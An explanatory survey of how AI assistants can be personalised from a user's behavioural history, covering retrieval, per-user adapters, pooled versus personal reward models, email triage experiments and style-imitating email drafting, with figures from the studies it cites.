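# Training AI assistants on a user's own behavioural history

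## Records of behaviour and the ways an assistant can use them

A personalised AI assistant is a language model that fits its output to one person. Much of what it could learn about that person is already in their behavioural history, a record of what they did, chose or wrote over time, as distinct from what they say they prefer. Suppose an office manager receives 40 emails every working day, or about 10,000 a year. The mailbox keeps each email and shows whether the manager answered, archived or ignored it. It also keeps the time and wording of each answer. Deciding whether to answer, read later or ignore an incoming email, for example, is called triage, so a year of email provides about 10,000 worked examples of triage. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives such records a simple form that suits email well: a situation, the action the user took in it, and optional details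 such as the time.

The examples may reflect judgement that the manager could not write down. If asked for rules, the manager might offer "clients first, newsletters never". The mailbox could show finer distinctions that the manager never consciously chose, such as replying to a supplier within minutes when a delivery date has moved but never about a price list, or ignoring a message to twelve people unless the finance director is among them. Economists would call the rule a stated preference and the pattern in the choices a revealed preference. The case for training on behavioural history is that choices contain information that rules leave out.

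Records of behaviour are imperfect evidence of a user's priorities. A manager may leave an email unanswered because they judged it unimportant, forgot it, settled the matter by phone, or never saw it because it arrived during a holiday. A quick reply may show that the message mattered, or only that it was easy to answer. Silence is the weakest signal because it has so many possible causes, while a written reply at least shows that someone read the message and thought it worth answering. A model that copies past choices faithfully will also copy the ones the manager regrets.

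People's behaviour can differ from their stated opinions even within one sitting. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four chat models side by side without being told which was which. The model they said they would pay most for was also the one they rated highest 72.3% of the time. Logged behaviour, meaning which model a person wrote to first and how much they typed, matched these explicit judgements only about 30–39% of the time, where random picks would match about 25%. The amount typed is a crude measure, since a bad answer can prompt a correction, and replying to an email is a more deliberate act. But the stated preferences were largely stable. When participants reread a description of their ideal assistant that they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still held. An assistant has reason to use both kinds of evidence, and to ask the user when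 they conflict.

### Prompt, retrieval or weights

The simplest method is to put the history in the prompt, the text a model receives with each request. The history can go in raw or as a profile, a short written summary of the user based on their records. At 200 tokens a message (a token is a word or part of one), a year of the manager's messages comes to two million tokens, which the model would have to process for every request. A profile is far shorter. Kirk and colleagues had the model GPT-4o write one for each participant, and these averaged 581 tokens. But a profile loses detail. A line such as "prefers brief replies to suppliers" leaves out what the manager did when a delivery was late.

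Retrieval means searching a user's records for items that bear on a request and placing them in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. The search usually runs on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that similar texts lie close together, and the system computes one for every record in advance. When a new email arrives, the system computes its embedding q and scores each stored record h by cosine similarity:

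(q · h) / (‖q‖ ‖h‖)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which a router first determines whether the request needs any history. If it does, the system places the three highest-scoring passages before the question.

A retrieved record can closely match the current task without revealing anything particular to the user. Different office managers would handle a delivery notice in much the same way, so a retrieved example can help just by showing the model what a sensible reply looks like. To separate this effect from that of personalisation, Liu and colleagues replace a user's record with a comparable one from someone else and measure how much of the benefit remains.

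The remaining method, fine-tuning, changes the model itself. It means training an existing model further on a smaller, specific set of examples, here the manager's emails and what happened to them. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. Keeping a full copy of a large model for every user would be wasteful, so researchers usually train a per-user adapter, a small set of added weights trained on one person's records while the main model stays fixed. The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Where the original model multiplies by a weight matrix W, the adapted one multiplies by W + sBA. W stays fixed, s is a scaling constant, and training adjusts the two thin matrices B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers,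 or 0.4% as many.

Over a whole model, a private adapter still adds up to 4.19 million numbers per user in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026), which compares such an adapter with the paper's own system. That system learns most of how to personalise from many users at once, then fits just eight numbers to each new person, which suggests that much of a "personal" adapter holds things that users have in common.

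| Method | Cost | Taking in today's mail | Deleting one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| History or profile in the prompt | Every request pays for the full text again | Immediate for raw history; a profile needs rewriting | Remove the message and rewrite any profile that drew on it |
| Retrieval | A search, plus a few records in the prompt | Immediate, once the message has an embedding | Remove the message and its embedding |
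| Fine-tuning or per-user adapter | Training and storage for each user, then short prompts | Needs more training | Retrain without the message, or discard the adapter |

Training is getting faster. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes a second network that generates an adapter from a user's profile in one step, with no training run for each person, and *ProTTT* (2026) reports that turning a user's history into a reusable memory takes 2.82 seconds and is done only once. Deletion is still difficult, because every training example changes the same weights. An owner can easily delete a whole adapter, but nobody can remove a single email from it. Individual records are easy to delete from a retrieval system, but unless the model runs on the user's own device, each request sends private text to the company that hosts the model. *Improving User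 Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) identifies this as the drawback of retrieval, which it calls the most effective family of methods, although Sui and colleagues' results contradict that ranking.

### Why the default is generic

Without any of this, the assistant answers the manager as it would answer anyone. That default manner comes largely from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to produce answers that score well. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how this was done for a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote answers and ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. The reward model took in a prompt and an answer, but nothing that identified the contractor, and returned a single number. The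 contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and the researchers warned that where people disagree, "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable".

Training fits the rewards to the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Suppose 60% of raters quite consistently prefer short replies and 40% quite consistently prefer long ones. The pooled data record only that short replies won 60% of the comparisons. The fit is best when σ(r_short − r_long) = 0.6, so the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 in favour of short replies. This gap represents a mild preference for short replies, which none of the raters has. A chat model that maximises this reward writes short replies for everyone, rather than 60% of the time, because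 they always score higher.

In practice, developers penalise the chat model for departing from its original behaviour, and a constant β sets the weight of the penalty. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the original odds of a short reply by e^(0.41/β). With β = 0.1, a model that originally wrote short replies half the time ends up writing them about 98% of the time.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when a reward model's input omits something that affects the ratings, such as who the rater is, training ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. This ranking reflects how often people prefer an answer, but not how much the choice matters to those who prefer another. In their hypothetical example, most customers of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would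 rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The trained chatbot therefore mentions the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who need it.

Most RLHF pipelines still learn one shared reward model, according to *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Pooling is less crude than the short-and-long example suggests, because the reward model also takes the prompt as input. If people who like long replies also ask different kinds of questions, pooled training can learn part of the difference in preference from the question alone, as Kirk and colleagues point out.

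### Reward models for one person

A per-user reward model bases its score on the user as well as the answer, so it scores long replies higher for someone who likes them. Training data is scarce because each person is willing to make only a few dozen comparisons, while a pooled model can learn from every rater's. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) learns a shared set of tastes and fits only a mixture of them to each user. To get more training data, it then scores a large pool of unrated answers, keeps those whose scores it predicts with high confidence for a given user, and trains on these predictions as well. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a description of the user and a weighted list of criteria before it scores any answers.

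Both groups evaluated their models on held-out data, meaning examples used only for testing. The table shows the share of comparisons each model predicted correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

| Test set | Users | Pooled model | Per-user model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Real | 63.2% | 70.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena | Real | 80.3% | 83.0% | Xu and colleagues |
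| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 88.8% | 95.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena, filtered for personal questions | Real | 67.2% | 72.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PRISM, filtered in the same way | Real | 63.3% | 65.3% | Zhang and colleagues |

For real people, then, the gain runs from 2 to 7.5 points. Zhang and colleagues raised their two scores to 75.9% and 68.1% by sampling 16 sets of criteria per user and adding scores from eight similar users. Personalising does not always help, as three earlier per-user methods in their comparison scored only 57–58% on Chatbot Arena, well below the pooled model. Another problem is that an inbox contains few ready-made comparisons between two answers. The closest equivalent is a draft that the user rewrote before sending.

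Putting a person's past comparisons in the prompt works worse than one might expect. Wang and colleagues tested reward models that receive a user's earlier choices this way by reversing the labels, so that the history described someone with the opposite tastes. On average, 85.95% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The predictions depended on the content of the history but largely not on which answer the user had chosen. When the researchers wrote the choices into a small set of temporary weights instead, the share of predictions that changed rose from 14% to 78%, and accuracy on one set of simulated users rose from 53% to 75%. These models had only about half a billion and one billion parameters, and larger ones may handle a history better. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a related failure. Adding a user's raw past questions lowered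 the accuracy of reward models, and a separate model that first turned those questions into explicit criteria restored it.

Personalisation shows a smaller benefit when people judge the answers themselves than it does in the prediction scores. In Kirk and colleagues' blind test, participants preferred the first answer from a model with ten learned vectors per user, trained on that user's earlier ratings, in 31.8% of trials. They preferred the answer from a model tuned on everyone's pooled ratings in 28.5%, the original off-the-shelf model in 22.0%, and a model with a description of the user in its prompt in 17.7%. Most of the gain came from tuning on a varied population; tailoring to the individual added about three percentage points, at the edge of statistical significance. The prompted model came last in large part because its answers were shorter.

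Experiments with hundreds of people are expensive, so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the output of another model. How reliable a judge is depends on the information it is given. Ma and colleagues gave their judge each user's written criteria, and it agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of answer pairs, though they had built those pairs so that one answer met the criteria and the other avoided them. Kirk and colleagues set a harder task. They gave GPT-4o a description of each participant and the transcripts of that person's four conversations, and asked it to rank the four models. It identified the person's actual favourite 40.1% of the time. Chance would give 25%, and participants' own ratings and rankings were consistent 68.8% of the time. Averaged over all participants, GPT-4o's ranking was correct except that it swapped the top two models, the per-user model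 and the pooled one.

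## Sorting one person's email

Email triage is a convenient test of whether a model can learn one person's judgement, because each email has only a few possible answers and the owner of the inbox can tell at once whether an answer is right. Adam Wiggins (2026), in *personal information firehose*, set out to run such a test on his own mail during a three-month residency at the research lab Ink & Switch. He expected a shortage of data to be one obstacle. A spam filter can pool reports from millions of people because they mostly agree about what spam is. People disagree more about which emails are important, and an email about a sale may delight one customer and annoy another. A triage model therefore has to learn from the few hundred or few thousand examples that one person can supply.

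### The experiment

Wiggins sorted about 350 emails by hand into three groups: priority, fyi and ignore. An OpenAI model turned each email into an embedding of 3,072 numbers. To these he added a few plain facts, such as whether his address was in the "to" or the "cc" line and whether he had ever written to the sender. He then trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, on three quarters of the emails. In its standard form for several labels, it learns a list of weights w and a constant b for each label k. For a new email with inputs x, it computes a score per label and converts the scores into probabilities:

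s_k = w_k · x + b_k, and P(k) = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_priority) + e^(s_fyi) + e^(s_ignore))

The embedding model, which is the same for everyone, converts each email into a vector. Only about 9,200 weights are specific to the user, and training them takes almost no time.

The classifier skips a message unless one label's probability is at least 0.5 and at least 0.2 above the next highest. A notice about a new device on an account scored 0.57 for fyi and 0.26 for ignore, so the classifier correctly labelled it fyi. A photography studio's satisfaction survey scored 0.45 for ignore and 0.35 for fyi, so the classifier skipped it, although Wiggins had labelled it ignore.

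The other quarter of the emails (90) were held out for testing. When the classifier had to label every email, it agreed with Wiggins on 74 of them, or 82%. Labelling everything "ignore" would have scored 47%. When allowed to skip, the classifier labelled 69 emails (77%) and got 64 of those right (93%). Its best guess was right for only 10 of the 21 it skipped, so the skipping rule did separate the easy messages from the hard ones. The table breaks down the confident labels.

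| Wiggins's label | Classifier: priority | Classifier: fyi | Classifier: ignore | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority (11) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Fyi (37) | 0 | 28 | 2 | 7 |
| Ignore (42) | 0 | 2 | 31 | 9 |

The classifier confidently misfiled only one priority email, a payment receipt for a passport renewal. It gave fyi a probability of 0.59 and priority only 0.18, which was reasonable because receipts usually belong in fyi. But Wiggins needed to print this one and enclose it with his application. Nothing about a receipt as such shows that, and training on additional ordinary receipts would only have raised the probability of fyi. To classify it correctly, an assistant would need evidence that he was renewing his passport, perhaps from an earlier email or a calendar entry.

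### How far the result goes

The experiment covers one user and few emails. The 95% interval around 82% is about ±8 points, so the true figure for this inbox could plausibly be as low as 74% or as high as 90%. Only 11 of the test emails were priority, and the classifier confidently found five of them (45%). That figure matters most to anyone worried about missing an important email, and its interval runs from roughly 21% to 72%. Priority messages make up less than 10% of Wiggins's recent mail, so he added older ones from his archive, which made the mix of emails unusual. Even with these additions, predictions were poor until he had more than 250 training examples.

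Wiggins also tried two language models. He gave GPT-5.2 criteria for the three labels but no examples, and it scored 68%. It did well on cases the criteria covered, such as newsletters, and badly on borderline ones. He then fine-tuned gpt-4.1-mini, a smaller model, on the same examples as the classifier, and it also scored 82%. This model had no option to skip, and it labelled six of the 11 priority emails correctly and the other five as fyi.

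These scores are little evidence of whether embeddings are better than language models for triage. The two systems that learned from examples tied, and the one that received only rules scored 14 points lower, so the comparison mainly shows that examples help. It also omits an obvious candidate, GPT-5.2 with all the examples in its prompt, which Wiggins considered a poor approach and did not test. At 200 tokens an email, about 270 examples would take about 54,000 tokens, which current models can easily accept.

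*Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) provides a partial check using a second inbox. Lucca labelled 231 of his own emails in Italian and English, mostly by confirming or correcting a model's suggestions. He then compared eleven systems, including a logistic regression that counts words and two-word phrases. The regression scored 77% at sorting messages into six types, such as request or newsletter. The best language model, Gemma 4 26B, scored 74% when given definitions of the types but no examples. That gap is well within the margin of error. Adding three examples of each type to Gemma's prompt made no difference.

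Two people who had never seen the inbox labelled 60 of the emails, and they mostly agreed with Lucca on message type but not on whether an email needed a reply. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement with him was 0.81 and 0.86 on type but only 0.15 and 0.05 on replies. Each of them thought that five of the 60 emails needed a reply, while he thought that 18 did. When Lucca scored the systems against the strangers' labels instead of his own, the classifier no longer ranked first on urgency or on any of the yes-or-no decisions. Like a wrong-user control, this suggests that the classifier had learned some of his habits, though not very well. On "needs a reply" it scored 83%, compared with 81% for the best language model and 74% for answering "no" every time.

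Accuracy also hides the mistakes that cost most. In Lucca's inbox, 68 emails needed a reply or some other action. The classifier dismissed 12 of them as noise (18%), and Gemma dismissed three (4%). Gemma, however, created 19 useless tasks to the classifier's two, and it left far more noise in the inbox. Lucca put a price on each kind of error:

cost = c × missed emails + useless tasks + 0.5 × useless drafts + noise left in the inbox

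This gives a total penalty of 12c + 9.5 for the classifier and 3c + 69.5 for Gemma, so the classifier does better only if missing an email is less than about 6.7 times as bad as getting a useless task. Most people would probably consider a missed client worse than that. A stricter threshold for calling an email noise cut the classifier's misses from 12 to 7. With so few emails, none of the differences in total penalty between the leading systems was statistically significant.

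Larger email tests from 2026 do not show how well a model can learn an owner's priorities. *Argo* (Ray, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) used mail from 137 inboxes at Enron, the collapsed American energy company. GPT-4.1 supplied the "correct" labels, so the scores measure how closely cheaper systems can match GPT-4.1's choices rather than what the owners would have chosen. A triage task in *EmailBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can follow explicit instructions, such as moving all mail from three named automated senders into one folder.

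In *firehose authentic use*, Wiggins then sorted all his mail with the classifier for 12 days. It confidently labelled 439 of 572 emails, again 77%, and he changed only eight of those labels, for an accuracy of 98.2%. The true figure is probably lower, because an error counted only if he noticed it, and people have little reason to search a pile marked "ignore". He was pleased that, of about 50 emails a day, two or three now reached him as priority messages, and he deleted filters he had built up over more than a decade. He was annoyed by the "homework" of reviewing the other 133 emails, sometimes ten or more at once, and doubted that less motivated users would put up with it.

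### Learning from actions instead of labels

Few people would label hundreds of emails before an assistant became useful. Wiggins's labels were also deliberate judgements made one message at a time, so his experiment does not show that a model can learn triage from behavioural history. Researchers call recorded actions "implicit feedback" when they use them as training labels instead of explicit labels.

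In 2010, Google was already using people's past behaviour to sort email for millions of users. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater) describes a system that estimated the probability that a user would act on an email, for instance by opening or answering it, within a few days of delivery. The system did not learn from a lack of response if the user had not had a chance to see the email. This removes one ambiguity of unanswered mail, since an email may go unanswered only because it arrived during a holiday.

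The model was again a logistic regression, in two parts:

s = Σ f_i g_i + Σ f_i w_i, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Each f_i is a feature of the email, such as the share of the sender's mail that the user reads or whether the user started the thread. The weights g were learned from everybody's mail and the weights w from one user's, so w only had to capture how that user differed from the rest. A new user could get predictions from g immediately.

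After each email the system computed an error e, equal to 1 − p if the user had acted and −p if not, and adjusted the personal weights:

w_i ← w_i + f_i × sgn(e) × max(|e| − ε, 0) / (‖f‖² + 1/(2C))

Here sgn(e) is the sign of the error, and ε is a tolerance: the weights don't change if the size of the error is below it. C controls how much a single email can change the weights, and the engineers set it higher when a user had corrected a label by hand. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features apply to an email, ε is 0.1, and the model estimated a 30% chance that the user would act on the email. The user then opens it. With C at 0.005, the estimate for an identical email rises to 32%. If the user instead marks it as important and C is 0.5, the estimate rises to 43%.

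Priority Inbox predicted users' actions correctly about 80% of the time. But people open a lot of mail that is interesting but not important, so Aberdeen and colleagues also looked at 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand. The shared model alone got 45% of these wrong. Adding personal weights cut the error to 38%, and adding a personal threshold for how high a message must score to count as important cut it to 31%. Users mostly marked messages that the system had misjudged, so it failed less often than this in normal use.

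Setting a personal threshold, which is one number per user, reduced errors as much as all the personal weights together. The engineers could not infer this number from behaviour, because users varied hugely in how much "important" mail they wanted and this did not correlate with their actions. Users had to show their preference by correcting the system.

Google also reported that about 2,000 of its employees who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading mail than colleagues who received similar amounts. *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010) reported that typical users spent 15% less time reading mail than Gmail users without the feature. Neither source describes assigning people to the feature at random, so part of the difference may be due to who chose to use it.

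In *A Content-Based Approach to Email Triage Action Prediction*, Mukherjee and Jiang (2019) treated triage as predicting actions such as reply, flag and delete, but tested only replies. Their data, from a defunct technology company, contained 429,084 emails received by 268 people over a year, and they kept the last three months for testing. They used one model for everyone and personalised it by giving it some of the recipient's recent emails along with the new one.

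The measure was AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen email that got a reply above one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. One version of the model scored 0.725 when given the last ten emails the recipient had answered. Adding the last ten unanswered emails raised this to 0.777, and averaging that version with a neural network gave 0.788. The model can learn little about the recipient from a single unanswered email, but it can compare ten of them with the answered ones.

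The same version scored 0.762 when it was given the last ten emails the person had received, without being told which ones they had answered. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing what kind of mail someone gets rather than what they did with it. Wang and colleagues found a similar result in their reward models, whose outputs depended on the content of a person's history but little on the choices in it.

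For a new user, Wiggins suggests mining the mailbox for replies and read or unread status, or letting a language model with a generic prompt label the easy messages while the user sorts the rest. Replies would be a poor substitute for his own priority label, because some important messages, such as a passport receipt, don't get a reply. The review pile is more promising, since together with his corrections it produced 105 labels in 12 days. At that rate a new user would reach 250 in about a month, although the pile would be much larger at the start. Gmail's design could shorten the wait, because the shared weights work from the first day and the user's corrections only adjust them.

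### When priorities change

Labels also go out of date. A recruiter's email is a priority for someone looking for work and a distraction once they have started a new job. Wiggins expected his needs to change within six to twelve months. In daily use he retrained the classifier once or twice a week, and one correction was enough for it to sort the next similar email correctly. But learning this quickly also means that one careless correction will make it missort the next similar email. In Gmail's formula, C controls this trade-off. Mukherjee and Jiang avoid frequent retraining because their model takes the most recent emails as input and so keeps up as the mailbox changes.

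All these methods work only if the user sees the relevant mail. Once a classifier has learned to file recruiters' emails under "ignore", a user who starts looking for work again may never open those messages, and so may never correct the classifier. The system could show a few ignored emails at random to check whether the user still wants them ignored, but that would add to the user's work.

Even a complete record of past choices would not fully solve the problem. *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada et al., 2026) followed 19 computer scientists for five weeks as they chose what an AI research assistant should do for each question, such as adding a section on datasets. A person's earlier choices were the best guide to their new ones, better than the preferences they reported. But when the researchers later revisited some of those choices, participants disagreed with their own earlier decisions because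 their goals had changed. The record could not have shown the new goals, so the assistant would have had to ask about them.

A user can also tell the system what has changed. Sreedhar, Kaul and Chilton (2026), in *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems*, gave eight people an email assistant whose categories and functions they could change by describing what they wanted. Over three days, the participants adapted their inboxes to their own work, mostly by modifying familiar ideas. The study did not measure how accurately the assistant sorted their mail. Some requests did not work as intended, and some hid emails by mistake, so participants had to keep checking the results and refining their instructions. This is less work than writing filters by hand, but it is still the kind of upkeep Wiggins wanted to escape.

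## Drafting replies in one person's style

A drafting assistant is harder to test than a triage classifier because many differently worded replies may be equally good. *Impersonation* (Gupta, Kondapally and Kiran, 2018) described an early design at Microsoft for suggesting replies that fit the user's personality. An emotional person might see "I am free as a bird; Let's go", and a reserved one "Ok. Let's go". One person's mail was too little to train the neural network, so the system would match each user to a similar person in its training data. Separate rules would check the calendar before ranking replies about meetings, so the design already treated the user's style and availability as separate problems. The paper reports no results.

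*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) found that models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's emails varied far more and were sometimes curt or annoyed.

### How Panza works

Panza is an email writer that learns a user's manner from their sent mail and can run on their own computer. It dates from 2024, and Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2026), in *Panza*, give the latest account of it. The user types a short instruction, and Panza turns it into a full email. Training therefore needs pairs of instructions and emails, but a mailbox contains only the emails. Panza fills in the missing half with a technique called reverse instructions:

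1. A language model reads each sent email and writes an instruction that could have produced it, in one to three sentences. For example, a user named David had turned down an invitation from Ernie to save time and energy for administrative work. The model wrote an instruction to decline Ernie's invitation and give that reason.
2. Fine-tuning then trains the model to produce the original email from the instruction. If x is the instruction and y_t is the email's t-th token, training minimises −Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)). This sum falls as the model gives a higher probability to each token that the user really wrote.
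3. When the user types a new instruction, retrieval adds up to three similar sent emails, which can supply facts such as an address.
4. The fine-tuned model writes a draft from the instruction and the retrieved emails.

At first, retrieval made the fine-tuned model's drafts less accurate, apparently because the model copied too much from old emails. Nicolicioiu and colleagues therefore added retrieved emails to some of the training examples so the model could learn to ignore irrelevant ones.

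Their preferred per-user adapter is a variant of LoRA called RoSA. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + sBA + S, where S is a matrix of mostly zeros that adjusts a few individual weights. Training it requires a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, as found in a strong gaming computer, and usually takes less than an hour. A compressed version needs under 15 GB and runs on Google Colab's free service, though compression lowered David's model's score for matching his wording by about a fifth. The finished model writes an average email in about six seconds on a MacBook Pro with 18 GB of memory. A user who also trains it at home never has to upload their mail, although the model may still reveal some of it.

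### Automatic scores

The researchers used mail from four Enron employees and five volunteers, with 150 to 742 emails per person, and held out a fifth for testing. They compared each draft with the email the user had really sent, using a measure of shared wording called BLEU:

BLEU = b × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

Here p_n is the share of the draft's n-word sequences that also appear in the real email, and b is a penalty for drafts that are too short. A second measure, MAUVE, compares a whole set of drafts with a set of real emails, and a score near 1 means the two are statistically similar. The table gives averages for five users, with Llama-3-8B as the main model.

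| Version | BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.116 | 0.006 |
| Original model with retrieval | 0.129 | 0.007 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.240 | 0.904 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval only when writing | 0.216 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval in training and when writing | 0.255 | 0.927 |

Fine-tuning alone raises BLEU by 0.124, which is 89% of the 0.139 gained from fine-tuning and retrieval together. Retrieval adds only 0.013 to the original model and 0.015 to the fine-tuned one. However, retrieval has little to add in this test because the instructions were written from the real emails and already contain most of the facts.

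The researchers also ran a form of wrong-user control, testing each person's model on the other people's test instructions. MAUVE was between 0.6 and 1.0 when the model and the emails belonged to the same person, and close to zero otherwise. But BLEU was about the same regardless of whose emails the model was trained on. Most of the BLEU gain therefore came from learning to write like a person at work instead of a chatbot, for example by leaving out "I hope this email finds you well". Only the MAUVE results show that the models learned an individual's style.

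Models need few examples to learn to write in one person's style. Those trained on 25 emails reached about 90% of the BLEU score of models trained on all the data, and 75 to 100 emails were enough to match the full-data score, though MAUVE continued to improve with more emails. Wiggins's triage classifier needed more than 250 examples to work well. One reason may be that every sentence of an email is evidence of style, while the whole email provides only one triage decision.

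Putting examples in the prompt worked less well. When given each of two volunteers' entire email history, GPT-4o scored 0.24 and 0.19 on BLEU, compared with Panza's 0.31 and 0.22. GPT-4o's MAUVE scores were below 0.01. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) also found that models struggled to imitate everyday writers from a handful of samples. Newer models may do better.

### Human tests of Panza

In the first of three human tests, six volunteers trained Panza on their own mail and rated its drafts from 1 (needs a complete rewrite) to 3 (would send with minor changes at most). Each rated drafts for 16 standard instructions and 16 based on their own held-out emails. RoSA models averaged 2.65, and the original Llama with retrieval averaged 2.10. Ratings differed a good deal between volunteers, and two of the six rated the original model higher on the standard instructions.

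The second test measured whether people could recognise a writer they knew. There were three groups of four people, and two people in each group had trained models on their own mail. For each of 24 instructions, the members matched four drafts to their sources: the two colleagues' models, a model of an Enron employee and the original Llama. They identified the colleagues' models about 64% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But the other two models were easier to spot, and someone who ruled them out could guess between the remaining two and be right half the time. In one group, accuracy for the two colleagues was only about 50%.

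For the third test, acquaintances of five authors judged whether emails were genuine or written by a bot. Each saw five emails of each kind.

| Source of the emails | Judged suspicious |
|---|---|
| The author | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Panza, trained on 80% of the author's emails | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Panza, trained on 75 emails | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Original Llama | 16 of 25 (64%) |

These samples are too small to show that Panza is as convincing as the author, and one judge rejected all five emails from the fuller model. Still, most of the imitations passed, even though the judges had been warned. Anyone who has received 75 emails from a person could attempt the same imitation. *It's time to act on the risk of efficient personalized text generation* warns that it could be used for phishing and fraudulent social media accounts.

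### Style and judgement

Sounding like a user is a different ability from deciding what the user would decide. Suppose a supplier, Tom, asks an office manager, Sam, whether he can deliver some desks on Monday instead of Thursday. Sam is usually flexible about dates, but three new employees start on Friday. Sam's real reply is "Hi Tom, Monday doesn't work for us. Thanks, Sam". Compare two possible drafts:

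- "Hi Tom, Monday works for us. Thanks, Sam" has the right style and the wrong answer. Seven of its eight words appear in the real reply.
- "Dear Tom, unfortunately we cannot accept delivery on Monday. Kind regards, Sam" has the right answer in a style Sam never uses. Only three of its 12 words appear in the real reply.

A score based on shared words strongly favours the first draft, which would leave three people without desks.

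Panza's tests measure style and how well a draft follows its instruction. They do not measure whether the model can decide what to reply, because each test instruction comes from the real reply, so it already contains the decision. For example, David's model would be told to decline Ernie's invitation. In the test with acquaintances, the judges saw neither the instruction nor any message the email was answering, so they could not have noticed a wrong decision.

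This is a sensible division of labour for many users, who decide what to say and leave the wording to Panza. But writing the instruction takes effort. *PersonaMail* (2026), which presents a tool for reusing a writer's choices of tone, found that people struggled to turn their goals into prompts. One participant described spending 20 minutes thinking about nuances before writing. An assistant that has a draft ready when the user opens an email would save this effort, but it would have to guess the user's decision.

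Hong and Li (2026) tested this harder task in *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications*. GPT-5.6-terra predicted 216 replies by eight Enron employees from the incoming emails, without an instruction. The researchers measured style error as the average squared difference between the predicted and real replies on 20 writing features. Retrieving up to three past exchanges cut this error from 0.096 to 0.051. Their full system cut it to 0.043 by adding the author's common words, the words typical of each relationship, estimates of how the style was changing, and a step that could revise the draft.

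BLEU remained very low, at 0.018 with retrieval and 0.027 with the full system. Panza scored 0.255, but the two studies used different emails and calculated BLEU differently, so the size of the gap means little. The scores also don't measure how many decisions were wrong, since a correct refusal worded differently would score badly too. The experiment shows that a model can get much closer to someone's style while still using few of the words they actually wrote.

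The system was meant to capture how an author writes to each correspondent, but the evidence that it does so is weak. When Hong and Li swapped the words typical of one relationship for those of another, style error rose by only 0.9%. None of the five changes they tested had a statistically significant effect on style error.

In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at whether models reproduce people's opinions. They fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to reproduce real responses, given a profile of each writer. Its responses matched people's tone well, but they were often too long and frequently took the opposite position. An LLM judge scored how well each response matched the writer's stance, from 0 to 100.

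| Model | Reddit comments on personal dilemmas | Enron emails |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 38.8 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuned to imitate responses | 22.7 | 28.2 |
| HumanLM | 49.9 | 32.4 |

Imitation made the model much worse at predicting stance on Reddit and hardly changed its performance on email. HumanLM instead learns to describe the person's likely beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating. During training, a judge compares these descriptions with the real response and rewards accurate ones. The model then reasons about these points before it writes. In a separate test, 111 people answered a Reddit post themselves and compared their answers with those of three models. HumanLM's answer was the closest for 41.4% of them, and the original model's, with reasoning switched on, was the closest for 30.6%.

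HumanLM's email score is still low, and all users shared one model, so the study does not show how well a per-user adapter would predict decisions. But it gives a good reason to train on the decision explicitly, because learning to copy the text of past replies may not teach a model what the user would decide.

### Learning from edits

Once an assistant is in use, the user's corrections provide new training data. Each edited draft gives a request, the assistant's draft and the user's revision. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses three ways to learn from this data. Supervised training teaches the model to write the revision. Preference training teaches it to favour the revision over the draft. The third method learns to predict how much the user will edit a draft and trains the model to reduce that amount.

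For preference training they use a method called direct preference optimisation, which maximises

log σ(β log[π(y′|x) / π_0(y′|x)] − β log[π(y|x) / π_0(y|x)])

where π is the model in training, π_0 is the original model and β is a constant. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again. The reward for a text is now β times the logarithm of how much more likely training has made it.

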